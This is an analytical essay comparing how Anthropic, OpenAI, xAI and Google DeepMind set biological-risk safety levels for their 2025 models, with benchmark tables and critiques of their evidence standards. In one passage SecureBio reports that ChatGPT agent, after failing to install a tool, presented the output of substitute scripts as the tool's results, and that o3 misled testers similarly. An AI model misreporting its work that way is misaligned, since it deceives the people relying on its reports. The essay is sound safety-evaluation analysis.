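The knowledge questions do not distinguish the models. Deloitte staff wrote the 33 questions, and outside experts graded the answers by hand against those of novices, people with degrees in the field, and experts with doctorates. Both new models did better than the experts on 17 questions. In the same document, Anthropic gives Sonnet 3.7's score as 18, although that model's system card reported 17. Anthropic considers the scoring unreliable because people graded the answers, so a difference of one question means nothing.

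On SecureBio's VCT, all three models beat the average expert. Opus 4 did slightly better than Sonnet 3.7, and Sonnet 4 did worse. Anthropic called the test saturated, meaning too easy to be useful. Ho and Berg think this was probably a mistake, because the best score at the time was 43.8%, by OpenAI's o3, which left plenty of room for improvement. The disagreement is partly about the test's purpose. The test can still show that one model is better than another, but it can no longer rule any of these models out, because they all pass the threshold.

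Anthropic had also changed what counted as reaching this threshold. It had required Sonnet 3.7 to perform consistently at expert level in every subdomain of virology, but the new models only had to match the experts' average. Sonnet 4 exceeded the threshold and remained at ASL-2, so reaching it on a single test was not enough to move a model to ASL-3.

LAB-Bench is a public set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory biology. Opus 4 reached human level on the questions about protocols, DNA sequences and cloning, but was substantially below it at interpreting figures. Anthropic required human-level results on all four tasks, so the figure score kept the model below the threshold. In the screening test, a model has to design DNA fragments that would assemble correctly and get past the checks at companies that make DNA to order. Every model met only one of these two requirements.

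For the red-teaming, Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience questioned the models over three days. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process, but that both models still made errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested. This is an impression, not a measurement, but it fits the results of the planning trial and the virology tasks, which showed the clearest differences between the new models.

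Opus 4's lead was much smaller on the harder tests for ASL-4. On questions about unusual ways of engineering harmless organisms, Opus 4 averaged 0.45, Sonnet 3.7 0.41 and Sonnet 4 0.37, with margins of error of 0.08 to 0.1. All three models scored clearly below the rule-out line on four of six computational biology tasks. Anthropic could therefore rule out ASL-4 for both new models with some confidence. Opus 4 was better mostly at helping people carry out known procedures, which is what the ASL-3 threshold concerns.

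### Whether both models faced the same standard

Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the long-form virology tasks. Both scores fall in the middle range, 50% to 80%, which Anthropic describes as "requiring additional evaluation". Anthropic said of these scores that Sonnet 4 "remains below our rule-in threshold".

That is an odd reason to clear a model under a rule-out policy. Opus 4's 72% on the second task was below the same cutoff, but Anthropic did not count that in its favor. For Opus 4, it asked whether the evidence could rule the threshold out. By that standard, Sonnet 4's virology scores would not have ruled it out.

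Anthropic does have a defense. The middle zone calls for more evidence, and most of the other evidence on Sonnet 4 was reassuring. The planning trial gave a ratio of 1.70, and the Deloitte experts found the model similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly weaker than Opus 4. There was also a precedent. Sonnet 3.7 had scored 69.7% on an earlier version of the virology test, and Anthropic said then that the result could neither rule ASL-3 in nor rule it out. It released that model under ASL-2 on the strength of the evidence as a whole. (The 69.7% is not comparable with Sonnet 4's scores. On the version used in May, Anthropic found that Sonnet 4 did better than Sonnet 3.7.)

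The defense is weaker than it looks because the reassuring trial used a less capable snapshot of Sonnet 4. If the "±" figures are 95% limits, that trial does not rule out uplift of 2.8 times either. On that reading, neither do Sonnet 3.7's trials. Its outside participants scored 24% ± 9% without the model and 50% ± 21% with it, which gives an uplift interval of about 1.2 to 3.7 times. A developer that read the figures this way and required the interval to exclude 2.8 times would have held all three models at ASL-3.

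Anthropic also described Sonnet 4 differently in two documents. The system card says the model's improvements remained below the ASL-3 thresholds of concern. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic's report on the new safeguards, says they "did not approach" those thresholds. The stronger wording is hard to reconcile with Sonnet 4's scores of 55% and 63.5% on a test that rules a model out only below 50%.

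Anthropic probably used a looser standard for Sonnet 4. It had good grounds for saying that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4 in the ways that mattered. But its policy required Sonnet 4 to be far enough below the threshold to do without the stronger safeguards, and Anthropic's grounds for saying so were weaker.

### A decision made in advance

After testing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote that there was "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards". According to Anthropic's report on the safeguards, the company decided after Sonnet 3.7's launch to protect its "next, most advanced model" pre-emptively, even if it had not yet determined that the protections were necessary. It said it wanted to be ready to apply the protections before they might be required, and to start early because it expected to need several rounds of improvement.

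Neither reason depends on how Opus 4 performed. Anthropic already planned to launch it under ASL-3, and presumably would have done so even if it had scored only as well as Sonnet 4. The results gave the company a further reason, and possibly an obligation, to follow that plan.

Anthropic's own explanations leave it unclear whether ASL-3 was an obligation or a choice. Its policy required the higher standard for any model the company could not clear. But in its announcement, Anthropic relied on a different part of the policy, which allows it to use a higher standard even when it is not sure a model needs one. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, also described the decision as a matter of judgment. *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* (Perrigo) quotes him as saying that when the risk is unclear, "we want to bias towards caution". Kaplan added that Anthropic was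 not claiming to know the model was risky, only that it was too close to rule the risk out.

Opus 4 was more capable than Sonnet 4, but that does not prove that the tests determined both levels. A plan to protect only the most advanced model would have separated the two in the same way without any tests. The tests mattered more for Sonnet 4. The advance decision did not cover it, so it would get ASL-2 unless its results were bad enough, and a ratio close to Opus 4's would have been hard to dismiss. For Opus 4, only the ASL-4 tests could have changed the outcome, since a bad result there would have called for stronger protections.

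### How strong the evidence was

Ho and Berg reviewed eight AI developers' biological testing in June 2025, a few weeks after the launch. They concluded that the existing tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They also thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3, because the tests were too limited to rule out the risk.

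These two conclusions are compatible, because Anthropic did not need to show that the model was dangerous. With the 5% cut-off from the earlier example, someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold can accept that the evidence of danger is weak and still want the safeguards.

Ho and Berg are doubtful partly because Anthropic has not published the rubric for the planning trial. Without it, outsiders cannot tell what kind of plan earns 63%, or whether the last 37 points are the difficult ones. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed rubric could help an attacker, but a company could safely disclose the range of possible scores. Anthropic was still more open than OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Ho and Berg found no clear risk thresholds for individual tests at those companies, so nobody could have checked their results in the same way.

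Sceptics also argue that making a weapon takes hands-on skill that comes only with practice, and expensive facilities that are hard to obtain unnoticed. A trial of written plans barely tests either. Ho and Berg accept that these objections have some force but think they may be overstated. Virologists do not seem to treat hands-on skill as much more important than other obstacles, and quite a lot of people already have access to suitable facilities. Ho and Berg expect that only physical trials could answer the sceptics, but even a physical trial could exaggerate uplift if it supplied a laboratory that a real attacker would lack, or understate it if it ended too soon.

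In 2024, Anthropic ran one small physical trial in which eight people attempted basic laboratory procedures, some with a version of Claude and some with only the internet. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (Anthropic, September 2025) reports that Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift. But all the participants did surprisingly well, including those without Claude, which left the model little room to help. Anthropic took the result as a hint that unwritten laboratory know-how may be less of an obstacle than many people think. The evidence for this is weak because the trial had only eight participants and used simple procedures, and we can infer very little from it about Opus 4, which did not yet exist.

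### Whether Anthropic settled the question

Anthropic presented the designation as provisional when it launched Opus 4. The company said in its announcement, according to the copy kept by Longterm Wiki, that "more detailed study is required" to assess the model's level of risk conclusively, and it promised to keep evaluating the model.

Three months later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, also under ASL-3 "as a precautionary measure" (Anthropic, *System Card Addendum*, 2025). The new model was not "notably more capable" than Opus 4, so the policy did not require a full assessment. Anthropic ran automated tests voluntarily but no human trials or expert red-teaming. On the two virology tasks, the addendum reports scores of 86% and 67% for Opus 4.1 and 84% and 72% for Opus 4. Anthropic therefore kept the precautionary level without new evidence on whether people could do more with either model.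 It concentrated on showing that Opus 4.1 was still below ASL-4. This made sense because the model already had the ASL-3 protections, but it could not establish whether the model needed them.

In September 2025, Anthropic still described the Opus 4 decision as precautionary. The Opus 4 models were then the only ones for which it said it could not rule out meaningful help to attackers. To get better evidence, it was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study to test whether AI can help non-experts do expert-level laboratory work. It was sponsoring the study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, with Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit.

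Four months after the launch, it was still unclear whether Opus 4 had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, and there was less and less practical reason to find out. Anthropic had already built the safeguards, so a finding that the model was below the threshold would have mattered only if the company wanted to remove them. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that had made the question important. It later judged the successor threshold "likely crossed" by a different model, Claude Mythos Preview.

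## ChatGPT agent and GPT-5: a higher level with similar scores

Between April and August 2025, OpenAI rated o3 below High in biology and chemistry when it released the model, then treated ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 as High. The policy and most of the tests stayed the same, so these three models are a good case for checking whether a higher level reflects higher capability. Scores on OpenAI's own tests barely changed. ChatGPT agent seemed better than o3 at finding and combining information from many online sources, although the evidence is weak. GPT-5 hardly differed from o3 on any published biology test, and OpenAI's main reason for its level concerned later updates.

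### What OpenAI said about o3

o3 was the first model OpenAI launched under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. In the system card for o3, OpenAI (2025) reported that its Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the test results and found the model below High in all three areas the framework tracks: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI therefore didn't have to write a Safeguards Report, though it said it had deployed significant protections anyway.

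According to OpenAI, several biology tests indicated that its models, including o3, were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats", and it expected them to cross that threshold in the near future. It had said the same in February about deep research, a tool that does multi-step research on the internet. o3 could also help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, but OpenAI considered this risk limited because such experts already know a great deal.

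In the framework itself, OpenAI sounded more confident, writing that even without safeguards, its most advanced models weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology. That is compatible with being on the cusp, but it leaves little margin. A model on the cusp would have had trouble passing Anthropic's rule-out standard, whereas OpenAI seems to have asked only whether o3 had reached High.

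A month before the agent's release, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said he expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach High, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). Unlike Anthropic's advance decision on ASL-3, his statement was a forecast about capability, and it gave no exact date.

### OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI ran the same four biology tests on all three models and added a fifth for GPT-5. It used helpful-only versions where relevant and tried different prompts and tools. GPT-5 sends each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. The High designation applies to the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI presents as the successor to o3.

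The long-form biorisk questions require written answers about five stages of creating a biological threat. OpenAI wrote them with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and used an older AI model to grade the answers after checking that model's grades against an expert's. Both o3 and the agent scored above 20% on every stage. OpenAI already considered this test close to saturation in April.

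OpenAI tested virology with 350 unpublished questions from SecureBio. In April every model beat the human average of 40%, including GPT-4o, which was then almost a year old. ChatGPT agent, tested with browsing on and refusals removed, scored no higher than earlier models. For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to a harder version in which the test-taker may have to select several answers, and the human baseline fell to 22.1%. All the models beat that too, but these scores can't be compared with those in the agent's system card.

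ProtocolQA is a public set of questions by the research organization FutureHouse about errors in published laboratory protocols. OpenAI changed 108 of them from multiple choice to short written answers, which makes them harder. The baselines come from nineteen scientists with PhDs, whose median score was 42% and whose consensus score was 54%. In April, a helpful-only o3 with browsing scored 43%, just above the median. In July, ChatGPT agent scored below 42% but still higher than any other model, because OpenAI had lowered o3's score to exclude answers it may have looked up online.

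OpenAI's published figures showed o3 beating the median expert on this test when the company decided o3 was below High, and the agent scoring below the median expert when it treated the agent as High. One percentage point on 108 questions is about one question, so the difference between 43% and 42% means little, but the order of the scores is still the reverse of what the levels would suggest.

OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific also wrote a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge. The answers are obscure to anyone outside the field, or known only to people who have tried the procedure. An expert at the 80th percentile scores 63%, and the experts' consensus scores 80%. All three models scored between these two figures. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), o3 still had the highest score in August.

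The test added for GPT-5, TroubleshootingBench, avoids material that a model could find online. Scientists wrote down 52 protocols they had personally used and wrote three questions on each, describing a realistic mistake and the failed result. Twelve other experts took the test, and OpenAI uses their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold. GPT-5 did best, one percentage point ahead of o3, which is a difference of one or two questions out of 156.

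| Test | Comparison score | o3 (below High) | ChatGPT agent (High) | GPT-5 (High) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk | 20% on each stage | above | above | useful answers on all five stages |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40%, later 22.1% | above | above | above |
| ProtocolQA | 42% (median expert) | 43% in April, later corrected to below 42% | below, but the highest score | below |
| Tacit knowledge | 63% and 80% | between, and the highest score | between | between |
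| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | one point behind GPT-5 | not among its July tests | highest score |

None of these results separates o3 from the other two models the way the levels do. Small differences are also less certain than OpenAI's error bars suggest. The company warns that its 95% intervals only capture how much a model's results vary when it attempts the same questions again, and leave out the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

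The tests may have been too easy to register an improvement on the long-form questions and on virology, where even GPT-4o had passed the original baseline. But tacit knowledge and ProtocolQA left plenty of room to improve, and neither newer model came close to matching the experts' consensus.

In its cybersecurity tests, OpenAI also found the agent about as capable as o3, and it kept the agent below High. Scores similar to o3's therefore led to a higher level in biology but not in cybersecurity. OpenAI says this is because its models were already on the cusp of High in biology.

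### SecureBio's assessment of ChatGPT agent

The best evidence for a real difference comes from outside OpenAI. Eight members of SecureBio's AI team tested a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI published a summary. They found that the agent performed about as well as o3 on tasks that gain little from consulting many sources, but better on tasks that gain a lot from it. They also thought this advantage gave the agent some qualitatively new abilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious user.

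Because SecureBio worked by hand through the chat interface, it tried only small samples of its tests. The "hard" questions were those o3 had answered correctly in at most three of ten runs, and the "control" questions were those o3 had always answered correctly.

| SecureBio test | Questions tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 15 hard, 10 control | control questions right, hard questions wrong, like o3 |
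| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 5 hard, 5 control | below o3, after a change in the product |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 5 hard, 5 control | below o3, after a change in the product |
| World-Class Biology | 10 that depend on literature search | 4 right, against an average of 1.5 for o3 |

Partway through the testing, the agent stopped working through long chains of searches, reasoning and code and began to answer after a single step of about 15 seconds. Its low scores on the pathogen and molecular biology questions therefore probably understate what it could do, and they aren't evidence that it was worse than o3.

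The World-Class Biology result is the one clear numerical gain, but it is weaker than it looks. If the agent had been no better than o3, with a 15% chance of getting each question right, it would still have scored 4 or more out of 10 about 5% of the time. SecureBio also picked questions that o3 usually failed. If o3's average of 1.5 comes from the runs used to pick them, o3 would probably do somewhat better on a fresh attempt, because some of its failures would have been bad luck. OpenAI doesn't say whether o3 could search the web in those runs. If it couldn't, part of the gap would come from web access, which the released version of o3 also had.

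SecureBio chose all ten questions because they required information from a single obscure publication or a particular set of publications, so the result can't show that the agent knew more biology in general. The VCT sample suggests that it did not know more, since the agent had 15 chances to answer virology questions that o3 tended to miss, and it missed them too.

SecureBio's practical tasks also gave mixed results:

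- The agent got a perfect score in nearly every run on a task that involves writing code to design DNA fragments. A helpful-only o3 got a perfect score as well, as OpenAI reported in August.
- On a simulated attempt to obtain a pathogen by evading an established control, the agent partly succeeded. It got past an error that had usually stopped earlier models.
- It failed to install a biological design tool, wrote substitute scripts, and presented their output as the tool's results. o3 had misled testers in a similar way after its tools failed.

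Two SecureBio virologists, who had 6 and 10 years of laboratory experience with dangerous viruses, also spent about 10 hours questioning the agent. They found it better than earlier models at citing accurate sources, including obscure ones. They could also ask for background, experimental design, protocols and practical advice in one request, while earlier models needed the work split up. The team as a whole found the agent more accurate than o3 at identifying the most practical ways to cause harm. These are expert impressions from a short exercise, but they concern the kind of help an attacker might want, which exam questions mostly don't cover.

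### What experts and novices could do with the agent

OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity specialists to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version. On average, they rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They judged it close to expert level on questions about protocols, troubleshooting and specialist knowledge. It did worse on tasks that required it to act, such as using design tools, perhaps partly because of technical faults and incomplete answers.

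This complicates the case that the agent was more dangerous because it could act. The specialists were most impressed by its answers, but on the other tests, its answers were similar to o3's. OpenAI asked the specialists to compare the agent with other models but published no matching average for o3, so we can't tell from the agent's 7.7 average whether it improved on o3.

The specialists saw substantial potential for uplift. They thought the agent could do days of research in minutes. This would most help graduate students and researchers from neighboring fields, because they already have laboratory experience. An undergraduate with some biology would still need practical skill and judgment. The agent also gave wrong details that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars. The specialists worried most about a persistent novice with resources.

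High is supposed to concern novices, so these findings only partly support it. But OpenAI's view of experts had changed. In April, it treated help to experts as a limited risk. By July, it had added experts to its threat model and said it had put protections in place for that case before launch. It did this on the advice of outside specialists who reviewed how an attack might unfold. The formal threshold was still about novices, but the company had become more worried about an ability it had already reported in o3.

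In one trial with novices, OpenAI had contractors with backgrounds in science and engineering, but not biology, take two one-hour quizzes on known biological threats. They took one with ChatGPT agent and the other with only a search engine and similar resources. On one topic, people averaged 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it. On the other, they averaged 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it. Combining OpenAI's margins of error gives a difference between −3 and +15 points for the first topic and between −13 and +11 for the second. Neither result shows a clear benefit, though a modest one is possible.

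But these contractors used a pre-release version of the product with its safeguards, so the trial is weak evidence of what the model could do without them. OpenAI rightly reported it as a test of the safeguards. High is defined by how much a model without safeguards helps novices. Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Opus 4 used such a model, but OpenAI classified the agent as High without reporting an equivalent trial.

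### Small steps, and readiness for later ones

OpenAI gave different reasons for the two designations. It based ChatGPT agent's designation on an incremental improvement over models that were "already on the cusp", and said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI believed that recent gains, though each might look minor in isolation, "can move the model across the High capability threshold".

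This is sound in principle as an argument about capability. A company should compare every model with the threshold, because if it only compares each model with the last one, it could release ten models, each slightly better than the one before, and never find a step large enough to justify a new level.

Accumulated progress doesn't explain why the level changed between o3 and the agent, because most of that progress was already present in o3. In the invented test from earlier, where the danger line is 60 points and the standard error is 10, suppose o3 had scored 55 and the agent 57. The upper bounds would be about 71 and 73, so a developer that has to rule danger out would declare the level for both models. The lower bounds would be about 39 and 41, so a developer that has to rule danger in would declare it for neither. Only a cut-off that fell between 55 and 57 would separate them. OpenAI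 published no such cut-off, so a change in how much proof the company wanted is a more likely explanation than a two-point gain.

OpenAI also wrote that the steps "can" move a model across the threshold, which is weaker than saying they had. The agent might have been over the threshold or just below it, and so might o3.

For GPT-5, OpenAI again reported no definitive evidence and said that the model "remains on the cusp" of High capability. It treated the model as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness for future updates to gpt-5-thinking". These quotations come from the web version of the system card, to which OpenAI added a section on monitoring the model's reasoning in April 2026, so the wording may differ from the original August 2025 edition.

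It is reasonable to switch safeguards on early in order to be ready. OpenAI expected the updates to make the model more capable, and safeguards that are already running are better than ones built in a hurry. GPT-5 was also the first model that OpenAI both treated as High in biology and offered through its API, the programming interface that lets outside developers build the model into their own products. When a suspicious request comes through the API, it's harder to tell whether it came from the developer or from one of the developer's customers, so OpenAI had new procedures to try out.

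But readiness is based on a forecast about later versions, so it is very weak evidence of what GPT-5 could do in August. OpenAI had made much the same forecast in April, when it expected its models to cross the threshold in the near future. If expected progress was enough to treat GPT-5 as High, it would have been enough for o3. OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" in April, when it kept o3 below High, and used the same phrase for GPT-5 in August, when it treated that model as High.

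The protections had also become easier to extend to new models. OpenAI reused the agent's monitoring models for GPT-5 and ran no new tests on them. It also applied them to gpt-5-thinking-mini, a smaller model that succeeded o4-mini, which OpenAI had not rated High. Under the earlier cost formula, this greater ease alone could have justified rating GPT-5 High, without any rise in capability.

### Whether o3 should have been High

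Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' tests for dangerous capabilities, made the most direct criticism a week after the agent's release. In *ChatGPT Agent* (2025), he agreed that the new model might meaningfully help novices, but thought OpenAI hadn't ruled this out for earlier models either. o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, and OpenAI had "never explained why it thinks o3 doesn't provide meaningful uplift".

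He complains that OpenAI declared the High level too late, and doesn't suggest that it exaggerated the agent's risk. He also found it very unclear how OpenAI judges risk from test results, or which results would worry it.

OpenAI had partly explained why it kept o3 below High. It said that o3 could mainly help experts, and o3 scored below the experts' consensus on ProtocolQA and tacit knowledge. Both points could justify that decision, but they also apply to the agent. The agent scored below the experts' consensus on the same two tests, and the specialists who tested it also saw the most benefit for people with laboratory experience.

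In OpenAI's defense, search and tool use could matter to a malicious user in ways that exam questions don't measure. A person planning an attack has to find scattered information, judge which sources to trust and put the pieces in order, and SecureBio found that ChatGPT agent helped with these tasks. A model can therefore save an attacker weeks of reading even if it scores the same as o3 on a virology exam.

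This is a good reply for the agent, but it has an important gap, because multi-step online research was not new in July. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) explains that deep research, released to paying users in February, ran on an early version of o3 optimized for web browsing. ChatGPT agent combined that ability with a visual browser and a terminal for running code. SecureBio compared the agent with o3 and not with deep research, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement on search-heavy questions had been available since February, when OpenAI considered its models only "on the cusp".

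So Stein-Perlman's criticism fits OpenAI's in-house scores, the VCT sample and the company's description of o3. The point about search explains the results on the World-Class Biology questions and what SecureBio's virologists noticed, but it can't explain GPT-5's higher level. On ProtocolQA, GPT-5 scored below the agent with browsing, and SecureBio found in its own testing that GPT-5 was broadly similar in capability to o3.

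OpenAI didn't raise o3's level in either announcement, even though o3 was still available in August. This weakens one possible defense of GPT-5's level, that it would make little sense to protect the agent but release an equally capable model without the same protections.

OpenAI did change how it justified releasing its models after April. In April it relied on what the models could not do. With ChatGPT agent, as Stein-Perlman puts it, the safeguards became "load-bearing" for the first time, because OpenAI now argued that its protections made the product safe. A company can only make that argument once it has protections it trusts. In April OpenAI was still "intensifying" its investment in them, and by July it had a monitoring system that covered all of the agent's traffic.

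OpenAI probably moved to High in July in good part because its safeguards were ready and it required less proof than before. The agent's better searching also gave it a reason to act, but if OpenAI had applied July's standard in April, it would very likely have treated o3 as High. High has since become routine for OpenAI's new models. In its *GPT-5.6 August Update*, OpenAI treats both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna as High in biology and chemistry, including the versions it offers to free users.

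## What common biology tests show about models with different levels

OpenAI's in-house tests cover only its own models. SecureBio gives the same questions to models from several developers, so its scores can show whether a model with a higher risk level does better than a competitor's model without one. In summer 2025, it tested GPT-5, which OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry, along with o3, which OpenAI had rated below High, and xAI's Grok 4. The three scored about the same on most tests, and the clearest gap did not match their risk levels.

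### GPT-5, o3 and Grok 4 on the same questions

SecureBio used four tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), Grok 4 answered only the 101 text questions, while the other two models also took the full version with images. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test has a similar format but covers pathogens that an expert panel considered especially worrying. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs. World Class Biology has 96 questions that require written answers and knowledge that only a handful of specialists have.

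OpenAI published the results in GPT-5's system card. The scores are percentages averaged over ten runs, and "±" is the standard deviation between runs.

| Test | GPT-5 (High) | o3 (below High) | Grok 4 (no declared level) | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, full | 41.4 ± 1.7 | 42.0 ± 0.9 | – | 22.6 |
| VCT, text only | 46.0 ± 1.8 | 44.8 ± 3.3 | 45.8 ± 2.8 | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities | 53.7 ± 3.2 | 58.3 ± 2.1 | 51.4 ± 2.2 | 30.8 |
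| Molecular Biology Capabilities | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.2 ± 2.1 | 51.7 ± 1.7 | 32.4 |
| World Class Biology | 47.6 ± 2.9 | 44.1 ± 3.3 | 37.4 ± 4.1 | – |

GPT-5 is behind o3 on three of the five rows and behind Grok 4 on molecular biology, though it should be clearly ahead if the levels followed these scores. On the text-only VCT, the best and worst of the three models are 1.2 points apart, or about one question.

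The exception is World Class Biology, where Grok 4 scored 10 points below GPT-5 and almost 7 below o3, much more than the variation between runs can explain. Without this test, the average scores on the text tests are 49.2% for GPT-5, 50.8% for o3 and 49.6% for Grok 4. With it, Grok 4's average falls to 46.6%, while the other two are close to 49%. OpenAI's models therefore probably had more knowledge of obscure parts of biology. But o3 shared most of that advantage, so the advantage cannot explain why GPT-5 was High and o3 was not.

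SecureBio also gave helpful-only versions of GPT-5 and o3 some longer practical tasks. On a virology design task, GPT-5 scored 0.825 and o3 scored 0.830, while other leading models scored lower. On writing code for a laboratory robot, o3 matched the human baseline of 0.22 and GPT-5 scored 0.15. Here too, the two models' scores were closer than you would expect from their different levels.

### How xAI treated Grok 4

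Grok 4 has no declared capability level, but this does not mean that xAI found it to be below something like High. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) compares the abilities of Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper successor, with Grok 4's, but assigns neither model a capability level. It gives test scores and concludes that Grok 4 Fast, with its safeguards in place, presents "a low risk for malicious use and loss of control". When xAI wrote about the biological safety of Grok 4.6 a year later, it again named no capability level.

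OpenAI's High level describes what a model can do before safeguards, while xAI's "low risk" describes the risk that remains with safeguards in place. Both labels could apply to the same model. GPT-5 could have been "low risk" in xAI's sense, since OpenAI also argued that its safeguards were sufficient.

Although xAI declared no risk level, in September 2025 it had filters against chemical and biological weapons on all its products. It also wrote that frontier models "significantly lower the barrier to entry" for creating bioweapons, a stronger claim than OpenAI made about GPT-5.

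The same document reports a VCT result that is hard to reconcile with SecureBio's. xAI reports 54.5% for Grok 4 Fast on the text-only questions and says that this model's dual-use capabilities are below Grok 4's. SecureBio measured only 45.8% for Grok 4, so the weaker model scored almost 9 points higher in xAI's test than the stronger one did in SecureBio's. xAI removed its safeguards for the test, but SecureBio found few or no refusals on its question sets, so this probably isn't the main reason for the difference. The VCT also has multiple-choice and open-ended forms, and a different form or prompt could easily change the score by several points. When one laboratory tests both companies' models, xAI doesn't have the large lead suggested by comparing its 54.5% with OpenAI's 46.0%.

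### Why small gaps are hard to read

Like OpenAI's own error bars, the "±" figures leave out the uncertainty from the choice of questions. For a score of 45% on 101 questions, the standard error from this source is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 101), or about 5 points. Models that take the same test share part of this error, because a hard set of questions is hard for all of them. The difference between two models is therefore more certain than either score. But a gap of 1 or 2 points is too small to rank models, and the 4.6-point gap between o3 and GPT-5 on the pathogen test could shrink or vanish with other questions.

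A bigger problem is that the result depends on which version of a model someone tests. SecureBio had helpful-only versions of both OpenAI models, and these often did worse than the ordinary versions.

| Test | GPT-5, ordinary | GPT-5, helpful-only | o3, ordinary | o3, helpful-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, text only | 46.0 | 40.6 | 44.8 | 40.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities | 53.7 | 42.9 | 58.3 | 46.0 |
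| Molecular Biology Capabilities | 48.0 | 48.2 | 49.2 | 41.1 |
| World Class Biology | 47.6 | 46.6 | 44.1 | 47.3 |

On the pathogen test, the helpful-only version of GPT-5 scored 10.8 points lower than the ordinary version, and the helpful-only o3 scored 12.3 points lower. Both drops are more than twice the largest gap between the two ordinary models. They are surprising, since a helpful-only model is meant to reveal full ability. However, the ordinary versions rarely refused these questions, so removing refusals could add little, and the extra training may have reduced accuracy somewhat. The choice of version can also change which model scores higher. In molecular biology, the ordinary o3 is 1 point ahead of GPT-5, but the helpful-only o3 is 7 points behind.

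Developers' own reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are not enough on their own to rank the three models. All three reports include the VCT, but *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) shows differences in how the test was run and reported. The o3 and Gemini results come from an early variant with a slightly different set of questions. Google's report gave confidence intervals but no human baseline, while the other two gave a human baseline but no confidence intervals.

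All the models in SecureBio's table also scored well above the experts, but this doesn't by itself show that they are dangerous. According to SecureBio, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert virologist on the VCT. Fifteen months passed before Anthropic activated ASL-3, with no sign of the harm we would expect if models became dangerous once they outscored experts.

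Nobody has established what VCT score, if any, would show that a model could enable a beginner to carry out an attack. A model that scores 45% might be far below that threshold or past it. The 23-point gap between the model and the experts doesn't help determine which, because the experts also have practical lab skills, equipment and colleagues. SecureBio itself treats the question as unresolved, and its *2025 in Review* lists a better understanding of "how advances in AI translate to actual risk" among its plans for 2026.

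### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Claude Opus 4

When SecureBio introduced the VCT in 2025, it reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% (94th percentile among the virologists), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% (81st), and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, scored 33.6% (75th). OpenAI had just rated o3, the highest scorer of the three, below High.

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's risk designation is the one from 2025 that best fits a measured improvement in capability. Google DeepMind gave the model a full evaluation because of "exceptional differences" from the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions from many fields, Deep Think scored 34.8%, compared with 21.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25.4% for Grok 4 and 20.3% for o3. It also beat the best earlier Gemini model on every biology and chemistry benchmark reported, including an early single-choice version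 of SecureBio's virology questions. Part of the gain may come from Deep Think following several lines of reasoning in parallel, which uses more computing power per answer, but a malicious user would benefit from that too.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind reported the biological alert for Deep Think, which had enough technical knowledge "in certain CBRN scenarios and stages" to count as an early warning. In this case, a more capable model received a more serious designation, although Google DeepMind left open whether it had reached the critical capability level (CCL).

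The comparison is weaker across developers. Deep Think's high scores on general questions suggest that it was stronger overall than o3 and Grok 4, but its virology score cannot be compared with those in SecureBio's table because of the version of the test used.

Claude Opus 4 is even harder to rank. Anthropic reported that it beat the average expert on the VCT, but nearly every leading model did by then. In later tests by SecureBio, Opus 4 refused to answer over 90% of the pathogen questions and more than half of the molecular biology questions. Its score on the questions it did answer was higher than that of a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's flagship almost a year later.

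The questions Opus 4 agreed to answer were probably easier than the rest, since it is unlikely to have known more than a model that much newer. Counting refusals as wrong answers instead would measure the safeguards. A model that answers 45% of the questions and gets 60% of those right scores 60% if refusals are excluded and 27% if they count as wrong.

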